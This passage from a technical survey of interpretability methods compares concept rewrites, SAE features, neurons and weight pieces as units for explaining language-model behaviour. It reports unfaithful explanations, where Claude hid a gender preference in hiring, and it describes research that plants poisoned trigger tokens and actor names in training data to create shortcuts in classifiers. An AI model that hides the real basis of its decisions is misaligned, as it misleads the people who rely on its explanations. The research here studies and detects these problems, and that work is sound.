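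Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues limit unintended changes by checking each rewrite. They accept it only if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two other concepts changed with it. Otherwise they request another attempt, up to five times. The model under study also does the checking, so a rewrite passes if the model fails to detect that something else has changed.

Rewriters also make changes of their own, such as correcting typing errors. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting each text twice. The paper studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a positive tone and deducts 0.5 for typing errors. A negative text with errors scores −0.5. If a rewrite makes the tone positive and also removes the errors, it scores 1, so tone seems to be worth 1.5 points. Rewriting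 that version back to negative gives a text with no errors that scores 0. The two rewrites differ by 1 point, which is the correct effect of tone.

Reber and colleagues proved that this method gives the right average effect under two conditions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their influence on the score must add to that of everything else. If the rewriter makes texts longer only when it makes them positive, the effect of length stays in the result. The method corrects averages over many texts, so it gives no guarantee for a single application.

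In the examples that Matton and colleagues checked by hand, GPT-4o made mistakes in 6% of the altered BBQ questions and 10% of the medical ones. In one case it removed the word "man" from a patient's description but left "he" in place.

### How broad a concept should be

Even with perfect rewrites, an analyst has to decide how broad each concept is. Suppose a model rates job interview transcripts, and one applicant went to a state school and has a regional accent. An analyst could change the school to a private one, the accent to a standard one, or both, and could call the combined change "background". The table shows how the rating would change under four invented rules.

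| The model's rule | School | Accent | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts 3 for a state school and 3 for a regional accent | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Deducts 6 for a regional accent | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Deducts 6 if either is present | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Adds 4 for a state school, deducts 4 for a regional accent | −4 | 4 | 0 |

If work experience is worth 5 points, then under the first rule it ranks above school and accent but below background. Under the second rule, the "background" score correctly shows a bias but not that the bias is entirely about accent, so an employer might remove school names, which would change nothing. A biased model looks fair under the third rule if school and accent are scored separately, and under the fourth if they are combined.

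Claude's explanations for the patient with anorexia always cited the disorder, but it had an effect of only 0.04 on Claude's choice of treatment, which made the explanations look unfaithful. Something close to the third rule may explain the low effect. GPT-4o had listed the patient's view of her own weight and her refusal of treatment as separate concepts. When it removed the words "noted to be anorexic", she still called herself "a fatty" and refused meals, so Claude could still infer the disorder. MedQA questions had about ten listed concepts on average, compared with four or five for BBQ, so overlaps like this could account for some of the lower faithfulness scores on MedQA.

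The drugs question shows the effect of merging concepts. Matton and colleagues had meant to score race and gender separately, but when GPT-4o changed the people's races, it also changed their genders. They renamed the combined concept "social identities", which had an effect of 1.24 on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 0.51 for gender alone. Subtracting one from the other would not give the effect of race, because divergences don't add up that way and race and gender may interact. The data support the conclusion that the people's identities mattered a great deal, but don't support one about race alone.

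Two concepts with the same name can also differ in what the rewriter changes. In the hiring task, Arcuschin and colleagues ended up with six versions of gender. Some changed pronouns, some changed first names and some added phrases such as "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4, four versions revealed a hidden preference for women of 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. The method discarded the other two because Claude had cited gender too often. Whether Claude hid its use of gender therefore depended on how the rewriter had expressed gender.

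Testing more concepts also makes each one harder to detect. Arcuschin and colleagues divide their significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts they test, to limit false alarms. With ten concepts, the threshold for each is 0.005. Splitting each concept into five lowers the threshold to 0.001, so the test may miss a small bias that it would have detected under one broad concept.

An analyst can avoid most of these errors for two related concepts by writing three altered versions, two that each change one concept and a third that changes both. In the interview example, the three scores together distinguish all four rules. Testing every combination of ten concepts would take more than a thousand versions, so it makes sense to start with concepts that a reader could infer from one another, such as a school and an accent. The report should give the exact edits along with each concept's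 name.

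## Using features and neurons inside the model as the unit

An analyst can score a concept only if someone has thought to list it. With units inside the model, the analyst needs no such list and can measure which parts of the model's computation changed the output. But a layer's activations form one long vector, which can be divided into units in several ways.

| Unit | What it is | What it assumes |
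|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One of the numbers the model computes | The model's own numbers line up with things worth describing |
| Direction | A weighted combination of those numbers | A property varies along a straight line that someone can find |
| SAE feature | A direction from a learned dictionary | Activations are sums of a few directions out of a much larger set |
| Group | Several neurons or features scored as one | The members do the same work |
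| Weight component | A piece of the model's weights | The model needs only a few pieces for any one text |

The analyst scores a feature or neuron by switching it off, or giving it the value it has on another text, and measuring how much the output changes.

### How an SAE's settings determine the size of its features

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers usually minimise the error in rebuilding the activations $x$ as $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the activation $f_i(x)$ of each feature:

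$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

A higher $\lambda$ penalizes active features more heavily, so fewer of them are active. Some SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the $k$ highest activations. In either case, a researcher chooses the sparsity and the number of features before training.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses coloured shapes to show how the sparsity penalty can change which features a sparse autoencoder learns. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, and "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each with an activation of 1. With six features, one per colour and one per shape, the penalty for a blue square is $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" feature can reconstruct the same activations, and by Pythagoras its activation is $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty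 is only about $1.41\lambda$. If the dictionary has room for nine features, training therefore favours one feature per combination, although the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

The number of features matters just as much. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small with the same sparsity penalty. These are three of them:

| Features in the dictionary | Active on an average token | Error | Average feature is active once every |
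|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 22 tokens |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 140 tokens |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 2,200 tokens |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many features as the smallest, but hardly more of them are active at once, so the average feature is active on about a hundredth as much text.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Researchers call this feature splitting.

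Splitting a feature can change a ranking in the same way as cutting a word into subword tokens. Suppose the base64 feature adds 3 points to an output over a whole text, and a feature for computer code adds 2. If the larger dictionary divides the 3 points into 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the code feature ranks first, even though the model and its output are the same.

#### Stitching two dictionaries together

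Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger SAE's dictionary only divides up what a smaller one already contains. They added features from the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction error rose or fell. If it falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, while a rise means that the smaller dictionary already covers that information and the combined dictionary counts it twice.

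The best predictor of the result was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two features that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no close match in the 768-feature dictionary. So a small dictionary leaves some things out altogether, and an analyst who uses one can't score them.

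The other features overlapped with those in the smaller dictionary, and Leask and colleagues could swap them in for their counterparts. Some came from ordinary feature splitting. Others resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined them, for example by merging "blue" and "square" into "blue square".

#### Taking features apart

To test this, the researchers trained a second SAE on the features of the first. This meta-SAE approximates each of the 49,152 feature directions in a GPT-2 dictionary by combining about four parts from a list of 2,304. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a rugby feature included one for words starting with "R" and another for Ireland.

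GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick the feature from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They conclude that no dictionary size gives such a set, and advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

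The stitching experiment is convincing evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE is weaker evidence that large ones contain compounds. The parts it finds explain only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts listed for "Einstein" don't fully account for it. Someone also had to choose the size of the meta-SAE, and a different size would probably give different parts. Even if a direction can be written as a sum, that doesn't prove that the model computes it by adding.

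#### Other sources of variation

Splitting may also occur because some properties don't fit on a single line. The days of the week, for example, can form a circle in a model's activations. Four features could each cover a quarter of the circle, or 24 could each cover a smaller arc, and no arc size is more correct than another. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that giving each feature only one direction causes splitting when the underlying property has two or more dimensions. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, addresses compound features by penalizing features that can be decomposed during training.

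Dictionaries of the same size differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features each on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) see such differences as a challenge to the search for canonical features.

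Training runs may find different features partly because training stops too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small model that does arithmetic modulo 113 and found that reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. A low error therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same features.

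### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the opposite view. They assume that each text's representation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a very large fixed set, which they call atomic features. They prove that this set is essentially unique if the features occur in enough different combinations. No other dictionary that reconstructs every representation exactly can use fewer than $K$ features per text, and a smaller dictionary must use at least $2K$ for some texts.

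Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for "sidewalk-tree" would save effort, but to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word that subtracts the sidewalk.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atomic feature, so a second theorem covers which ones they find. Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ if:

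$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit, and $C$ is a constant. The most common features should therefore appear first and stay as the dictionary grows.

The guarantee is loose because the theorem predicts that some features will persist, but not how many. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. For 4,096 features, that means 64 times some constant.

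#### What the experiments found

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. They counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 72.6% of features for Google's model and 69.4% for Nvidia's had a match in all five larger SAEs.

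They also trained SAEs on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across collections, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions.

They explain splitting with a general feature, such as "pet", and two specific ones, "dog" and "cat". If a dictionary has room for only one feature, it learns something close to "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn all of them separately, so "pet" reappears.

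They saw this happen with a feature for the initial letter "a". It caught 96% of the "ab" cases in the smallest SAE, 24% in one with 2,048 features and 95% in the largest. But when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest one, the dip disappeared. So in this experiment, splitting came mainly from allowing too few features to be active at once.

Large dictionaries also separated concepts that small ones had combined. One feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The 131,072-feature dictionary had a separate feature for each.

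*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar position with a different argument. It sets conditions under which a sparse description is unique, and reports that 99.8% of its "atoms" meet them, compared with 68.2% of SAE features and 0.5% of neurons. Because the paper defines both the atoms and the test, these figures are weak evidence that atoms make better explanations.

#### Whether the two results conflict

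Most of the measurements are compatible because they concern different features. Peng and colleagues followed the features of a small dictionary, and the roughly 3,000 that persist make up about 2% of the 131,072 features in the largest one. Leask and colleagues found that many features of a large dictionary resemble compounds. Both findings can be true of the same dictionary. The 30% agreement between seeds is also compatible with these findings, because Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

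The conclusions conflict. Leask and colleagues doubt that larger SAEs will ever arrive at a canonical set, while Peng and colleagues expect them to recover more and more of one if the sparsity is right. The difference in sparsity may explain much of this conflict. The GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold with only about 40 features active on each token, and Peng and colleagues expect compounds under that condition. In their own work, they let the number of active features rise from 32 to 128.

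The models differ too. An embedding model produces one list of numbers for a whole text, whereas Leask and colleagues used activations at single tokens, in models that predict the next one. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such activations next. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on GPT-2 with several times as many active features could settle much of the dispute. If the "Einstein" feature still split into smaller features, sparsity would not be the reason for the split.

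Even a canonical dictionary would leave the analyst with a choice of unit. The largest dictionary of Peng and colleagues contains features for food, for potatoes and for hash browns, and a text about hash browns can activate all three. The scores of such nested features are also not fixed. If $a_p$ and $a_d$ are the directions for "pet" and "dog", with activations $z_p$ and $z_d$, then for any $c \ge 0$:

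$$z_p a_p + z_d a_d = (z_p + c z_d)\, a_p + z_d\, (a_d - c\, a_p)$$

The two sides are equal, and both versions of each feature are active on the same texts. Peng and colleagues therefore prove only that an SAE recovers when nested features are active, not their exact directions. That is a serious gap for attribution. Suppose both activations are 1, and the output gains 1 point from the "pet" direction and 2 from "dog". With $c = 0$, switching off "pet" lowers the output by 1 point and switching off "dog" lowers it by 2. With $c = 1$, switching off "pet" lowers it by 2 and switching off "dog" lowers it by 1. The ranking reverses, although an analyst would give the features the same names in both dictionaries.

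### Comparing units on a known variable

If researchers already know what a model should be computing, they can test which unit isolates it best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for research on the inside of language models, does this by transplanting activations. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 may represent that it has to carry a one. Researchers select the units thought to hold this information and give them the values they have when the model adds 30 and 47, which requires no carrying. If the selection is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

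They compared five ways of dividing up the activations. For three of them, a training procedure picked the units that worked best. The table shows the percentage of transplants that had the expected result in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers and sets of test pairs.

| Unit | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Carrying the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the variable | 74 | 75 | 54 |
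| Single dimensions of the activations | 69 | 68 | 47 |
| Principal components | 72 | 62 | 37 |
| SAE features | 55 | 64 | 38 |
| All the activations at once | 47 | 53 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons. They use "neuron" to mean a single dimension of any list of activations. Distributed alignment search, the method in the first row, did best overall. It is also the only method that learns its directions from examples of the variable, so the researchers treat it as a target for other methods.

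This is a fair test of whether SAE features suit variables that someone can already specify, but it doesn't test whether SAEs can find things nobody has specified, which is the main reason for training them. The researchers used ready-made SAEs, and other sizes or sparsities might have done better. They also left out every example the model gets wrong, though analysts often want to explain an answer because it was wrong.

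A follow-up competition raised the top scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team added non-linear functions to the method in the first row. This raised the method's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country, but did not improve it for carrying the one.

Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't have. The method itself may have learned which continent each city is in. They call for more controls. One possible control is to assign the cities random continents and train the method again. If it still does well, its success with the real continents is not evidence about the model.

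### The case for neurons

Researchers use the word "neuron" in two ways. The MLP, a part of each layer, computes a long list of numbers and applies a non-linear function to each one. It then mixes these numbers into a shorter list, its output, and adds that to the residual stream. In *MIB*, any number in any of these lists counts as a neuron. Other researchers use the word only for the numbers before the mixing.

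*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons should have used the numbers inside a layer before they are mixed together, instead of the numbers after. The non-linear function acts separately on each number before the mixing, which encourages each one to develop its own role during training. It doesn't have this effect on the numbers after the mixing.

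One experiment compared two choices of unit on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The goal was to find a small set of units, called a circuit, that could do the task with every other unit held at its average. Circuits made of neuron activations, which the MLP mixes to produce its outputs, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the outputs themselves.

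SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits until the researchers replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, which treats the non-linear parts of the model as fixed while it passes credit back. RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten they had used. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely, and removing them nearly eliminated that preference. Neuron circuits were now about as small as SAE circuits, so some of the apparent advantage of SAE features had come from the attribution method. This is another reason to hold the method fixed when comparing units.

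Neurons also have the practical advantages of needing no extra training and leaving no unexplained remainder, whereas an SAE's reconstructed activations always differ from the real ones. In the comparison with neurons, SAE circuits could include this remainder as a separate unit, although nobody can say what it means.

Two hundred neurons are too many for a person to read. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of them by hand and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. The unit a person reads is therefore a group, and someone has to decide which neurons belong in each one.

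#### Goodfire's measurements

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, go further. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and report three main results:

- Few activations matter at a time. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the others. The researchers identify a role by tracing which neurons feed into a neuron and which ones use its output.
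- Short descriptions predict when a neuron is active. Using them, a second model could tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. When simulated activations replaced a neuron's real ones, they repaired 73% of the damage that could have been repaired.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

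The essay also disputes that superposition is why neurons respond to mixed kinds of text. In its account, a neuron first responds to one pattern and then to neighbouring ones as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who looked only at the last stage might have thought the combination was arbitrary.

These numbers depend heavily on where the researcher sets the boundary between active and inactive texts. Telling active texts from random ones is fairly easy, because random texts are rarely close to the topic. Goodfire's descriptions are also most accurate for the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. Cammarata acknowledges that a neuron's subject looks broader when weak activations are included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and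 to steam engines.

Whether a neuron has one job or several depends on how finely one counts features, which is the same issue as in feature splitting. Someone who counts each kind of car as a feature will find several features in a neuron that responds to all cars, while Cammarata counts such a neuron as having one job. Goodfire's results are good evidence that a neuron's strong activations have a describable subject. They are weaker evidence against superposition, because whether a model represents more properties than it has neurons also depends on how finely one counts properties.

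#### Whether the result depends on the texts

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, posted four days after the paper appeared, the pseudonymous researcher testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used. The researcher argues that people need explanations most when a model behaves unexpectedly, so descriptions should also work on unusual inputs, and suggests testing them on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that appear only in the prompt. The post contains no experiment, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the descriptions fail.

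The same question applies to SAEs, with larger consequences. When Peng and colleagues changed the training texts, between 41% and 74% of the features had no match, so new texts can change the units themselves as well as their descriptions. A neuron is fixed by the model's weights, so new texts may show that its description is wrong, but its activation and its score on a given input stay the same.

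### Pieces of weights and descriptions in words

Neurons and features describe what a model computes on a text. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights that do the computing. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, from its input and writes one direction, $U_c$, to its output. The method looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one text. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces should also preserve the output, even when an adversary chooses the combination to do the most harm.

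These conditions should prevent splitting. Suppose a single weight of 1 handles all base64 text. A piece for letters and a piece for digits would each have to equal 1 to handle their text alone, but together they would add up to 2 instead of the original 1. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than in methods based on activations. Their pieces can also describe attention, which MLP neurons leave out, and one piece often spans several attention heads. So far, they have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

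Another alternative is to describe activations in sentences instead of using a fixed list of units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns activations into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. After training, the rebuilt activations explained 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

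The describing model determines how detailed the text is. The training goal doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Those summaries were short paragraphs with headings, and the descriptions kept that form. Different summaries might have led the model to divide the same activations more finely or more coarsely.

An analyst can measure the effect of part of a description by editing that part, rebuilding the activations from the original and edited descriptions, and adding the difference to the model's own activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The rhyme changed as intended about half of the time. Because they made all the edits at once, the effect can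 be attributed only to the whole set, not to any single edit.

Descriptions can also contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might include a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, so a theme is a safer unit than a name or a number. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

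### Concepts that take several tokens

Some tools describe activations using tokens. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's final step to activations from an earlier layer and lists the vocabulary items they would favour. This works for "Texas" if the vocabulary contains it. No single item means "Golden Gate Bridge", so the list might show "Golden", which could equally refer to a retriever. The vocabulary also has no item for an idea such as "this conversation may be a test", which natural language autoencoders did find in Claude. SAE features aren't tied to tokens, since Templeton and colleagues found one for the bridge, but an SAE can describe activations only with the features in its dictionary.

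A concept can also be spread over the activations at several tokens. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two units, so a neuron that contributes a little at each of five tokens may rank below one that contributes more at a single token. Adding up its scores over all five could reverse the order. Both rankings are legitimate, but the first is more useful for finding where in the text something happened, and the second for finding which neuron was involved.

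*MIB* largely avoids the problem in one of its tasks by using only names that are single tokens. In the addition task, Llama 3.1's tokenizer keeps a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma 2's splits it into digits. The learned directions found the carried one 54% of the time in Llama but only 31% in Gemma, which is no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues think the tokenizers are the likely reason. If so, the result for Gemma shows only that the carried one wasn't at the tokens they examined.

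### What to record about the units

Two explanations can both say "SAE features" or "neurons" and refer to quite different things. Another person needs the following details to reproduce or judge the scores:

- **The place.** Give the model, the layer and the exact list of numbers. For neurons, state whether they come from before or after the MLP's mixing step.
- **The dictionary.** For an SAE, give its type, the number of features, the average number active per token and the reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues publish most of this for each of their SAEs. One has 24,576 features with 42.9 active on average, and using its rebuilt activations preserves 97.5% of the predictive performance that GPT-2 would lose if the activations were set to zero.
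- **The training.** Record the texts, the length of training and the random seed, or the exact file if the SAE is a public one. For directions learned from examples, include the examples and the results of any control with random labels.
- **The grouping.** List the members of each group and say who or what put them together. Arora and colleagues, for instance, also left 12 neurons out of their circuits by hand.
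- **The intervention.** State whether switching a unit off meant setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another text, and whether the scores cover one token or add up several.
- **The remainder.** Give the score of whatever the units leave unexplained. If it is higher than that of the top feature, the ranking omits the largest influence.
- **The descriptions.** Say which model or person wrote them, from which texts, and how strong an activation had to be to count. For a description in free text, keep the full wording and the share of variance that it explains.

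With an SAE, the easiest check is to repeat the scoring with a dictionary of a different size, since developers often publish several for the same layer. A feature that keeps its rank and description in both dictionaries deserves more trust than one that appears in only one. If a feature splits into several in the other dictionary, the analyst can switch them all off together and compare their joint score with the original feature's score.

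## Which shortcuts and behaviours each unit reveals or hides

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a film-review classifier that does well on its test data relies on a shortcut. The analyst has to choose an explanatory unit without knowing what the shortcut might be. It could be a single word, a pattern of several words, or a property such as the writer's gender that is reflected throughout the text. A unit that exposes one of these can hide another. Researchers can test this by planting a shortcut in the training data, so that they know what a good explanation should reveal.

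### Planting words that give away the label

Sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews can learn to look for a rating such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. The "3" means nothing alone, so this shortcut needs several words in a certain order. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, imitated such patterns with invented tokens that appeared nowhere in the original data. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

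- **Single token.** One invented token means label 0, and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens give away the label only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first gives away the label.

The researchers copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. These copies made the training data 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single invented tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not reliably predict the label.

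They then trained BERT and an LSTM on the mixture. On new texts whose labels followed the planted rule, both models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so the models trained on the mixture must have been using the planted tokens.

The measure of success was precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted ones. It counts only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. These are the results for long film reviews, with Integrated Gradients using mask tokens as the baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM:

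| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | Input × gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LSTM | Size of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
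| LSTM | Input × gradient | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

All four methods found the LSTM's single token almost every time, so that test alone would have made them look equally good. They differed once the shortcut needed two tokens. The best method depended on the model. Gradient size, the simplest of the four, was best for BERT but found only about half of the planted tokens in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. Settings also affected the results. Using zeros instead of mask tokens as the baseline lowered the precision of Integrated Gradients for BERT's single token from 0.99 to 0.59.

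Even exact attribution scores for individual tokens would not reveal a rule that depends on the order of two tokens. Suppose a classifier adds 1 point if token A comes before token B, subtracts 1 if B comes first, and does nothing if either is missing. Each token's Shapley value is 0.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when B does. If the two orders are equally common, an analyst who ranks tokens by their average score over many texts gets zero for both. Averaging absolute values keeps both tokens on the list of influential tokens but still doesn't show that their order matters. The analyst can discover this by swapping the two tokens in a few texts.

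These planted shortcuts were easier to find than most real ones because they predicted the label perfectly and their tokens had no other meaning. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once. They chose shortcuts made of words because token scores suit that kind of shortcut, and they doubted that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words.

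### Tracing an actor's name to attention heads

A more realistic shortcut is a rare word with a meaning of its own, such as an actor's name in a film review. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The insertions affected only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews.

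At test time, replacing the original actor in positive reviews with the "negative" actor lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and replacing the original actor in negative reviews with the "positive" one lowered it from 70% to 33%. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review whose actor was associated with the opposite label. Misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points when each name was in 0.1% of the training reviews and appeared with the expected label only 80% of the time.

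The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible, treating each attention head and each whole MLP layer as a unit. They ran the model on a review with a shortcut name and on the same review with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens. They transplanted one unit's activations at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the model's preference between the labels changed.

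Three attention heads in late layers had the largest direct effect, and one of them had a far larger effect than the others. That head attended more to the shortcut name than to random names, and its output shifted the prediction towards a label. Earlier MLP layers, mainly the first, supplied the information about the name that these heads used. Transplanting this whole route from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a random name reproduced 11.0 points of a 19.5-point fall in accuracy, so a substantial part of the effect came through other routes.

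With the influential heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points instead of 30. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than 1 point. Most of the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the "positive" actor, where accuracy was 62%, compared with 73% with the original names.

The heads therefore showed where the shortcut was and offered a way to remove it, but a high score for a head doesn't say which name set it off. For that, Eshuijs and colleagues converted the scores of the heads back into token scores:

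$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{h} A_{h,i} \, L_{h,i}$$

Here $A_{h,i}$ is the weight attention head $h$ gives to token $i$ when the model makes its prediction, and $L_{h,i}$ is how strongly the information the head would copy from that token favours one label over the other. The sum covers only the heads with a large effect. This method and LIME separated shortcut names from random names better than Integrated Gradients did, and this method usually produced the widest gap. It also needs only one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

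Names often consist of several tokens, so the researchers tried scoring each name by the sum and by the maximum of its token scores. The choice made little difference overall, which is expected when the random names and the shortcut names have the same number of tokens.

The new method also tends to credit the token at which the model has worked something out. In the rating "4/10", it gives "10" a higher score than "4", since the meaning is clear only after both numbers. Even when the model processes a sentence properly, the credit could go to the final full stop, because a model can gather information about the whole sentence there. An analyst who finds a full stop at the top of the list should check the preceding words before concluding that punctuation is the shortcut.

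### A shortcut that runs through a whole biography

A biography can reveal its subject's gender in many places, whereas an actor's name appears in only one. Word scores may therefore divide the effect of gender among many words or miss it, as in the job application example. A score for a feature inside the model can combine these effects, because an analyst can add up what the feature contributes at every token. For example, a feature that responds to "she" and adds 0.5 points at each of six places gets a single score of 3.

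Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this in a method called SHIFT, which removes a classifier's shortcuts without labelled examples of what they are. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier was a simple one that read the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT had four steps:

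1. The researchers estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the biased training set, and kept those with a large effect. There were 67.
2. They read texts that activated each feature strongly, looked at which words it made more likely, and decided whether it was relevant to profession. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN".
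3. They set the features they had judged irrelevant to zero. There were 55.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the simple classifier on the same biased data, with those features still switched off.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst.

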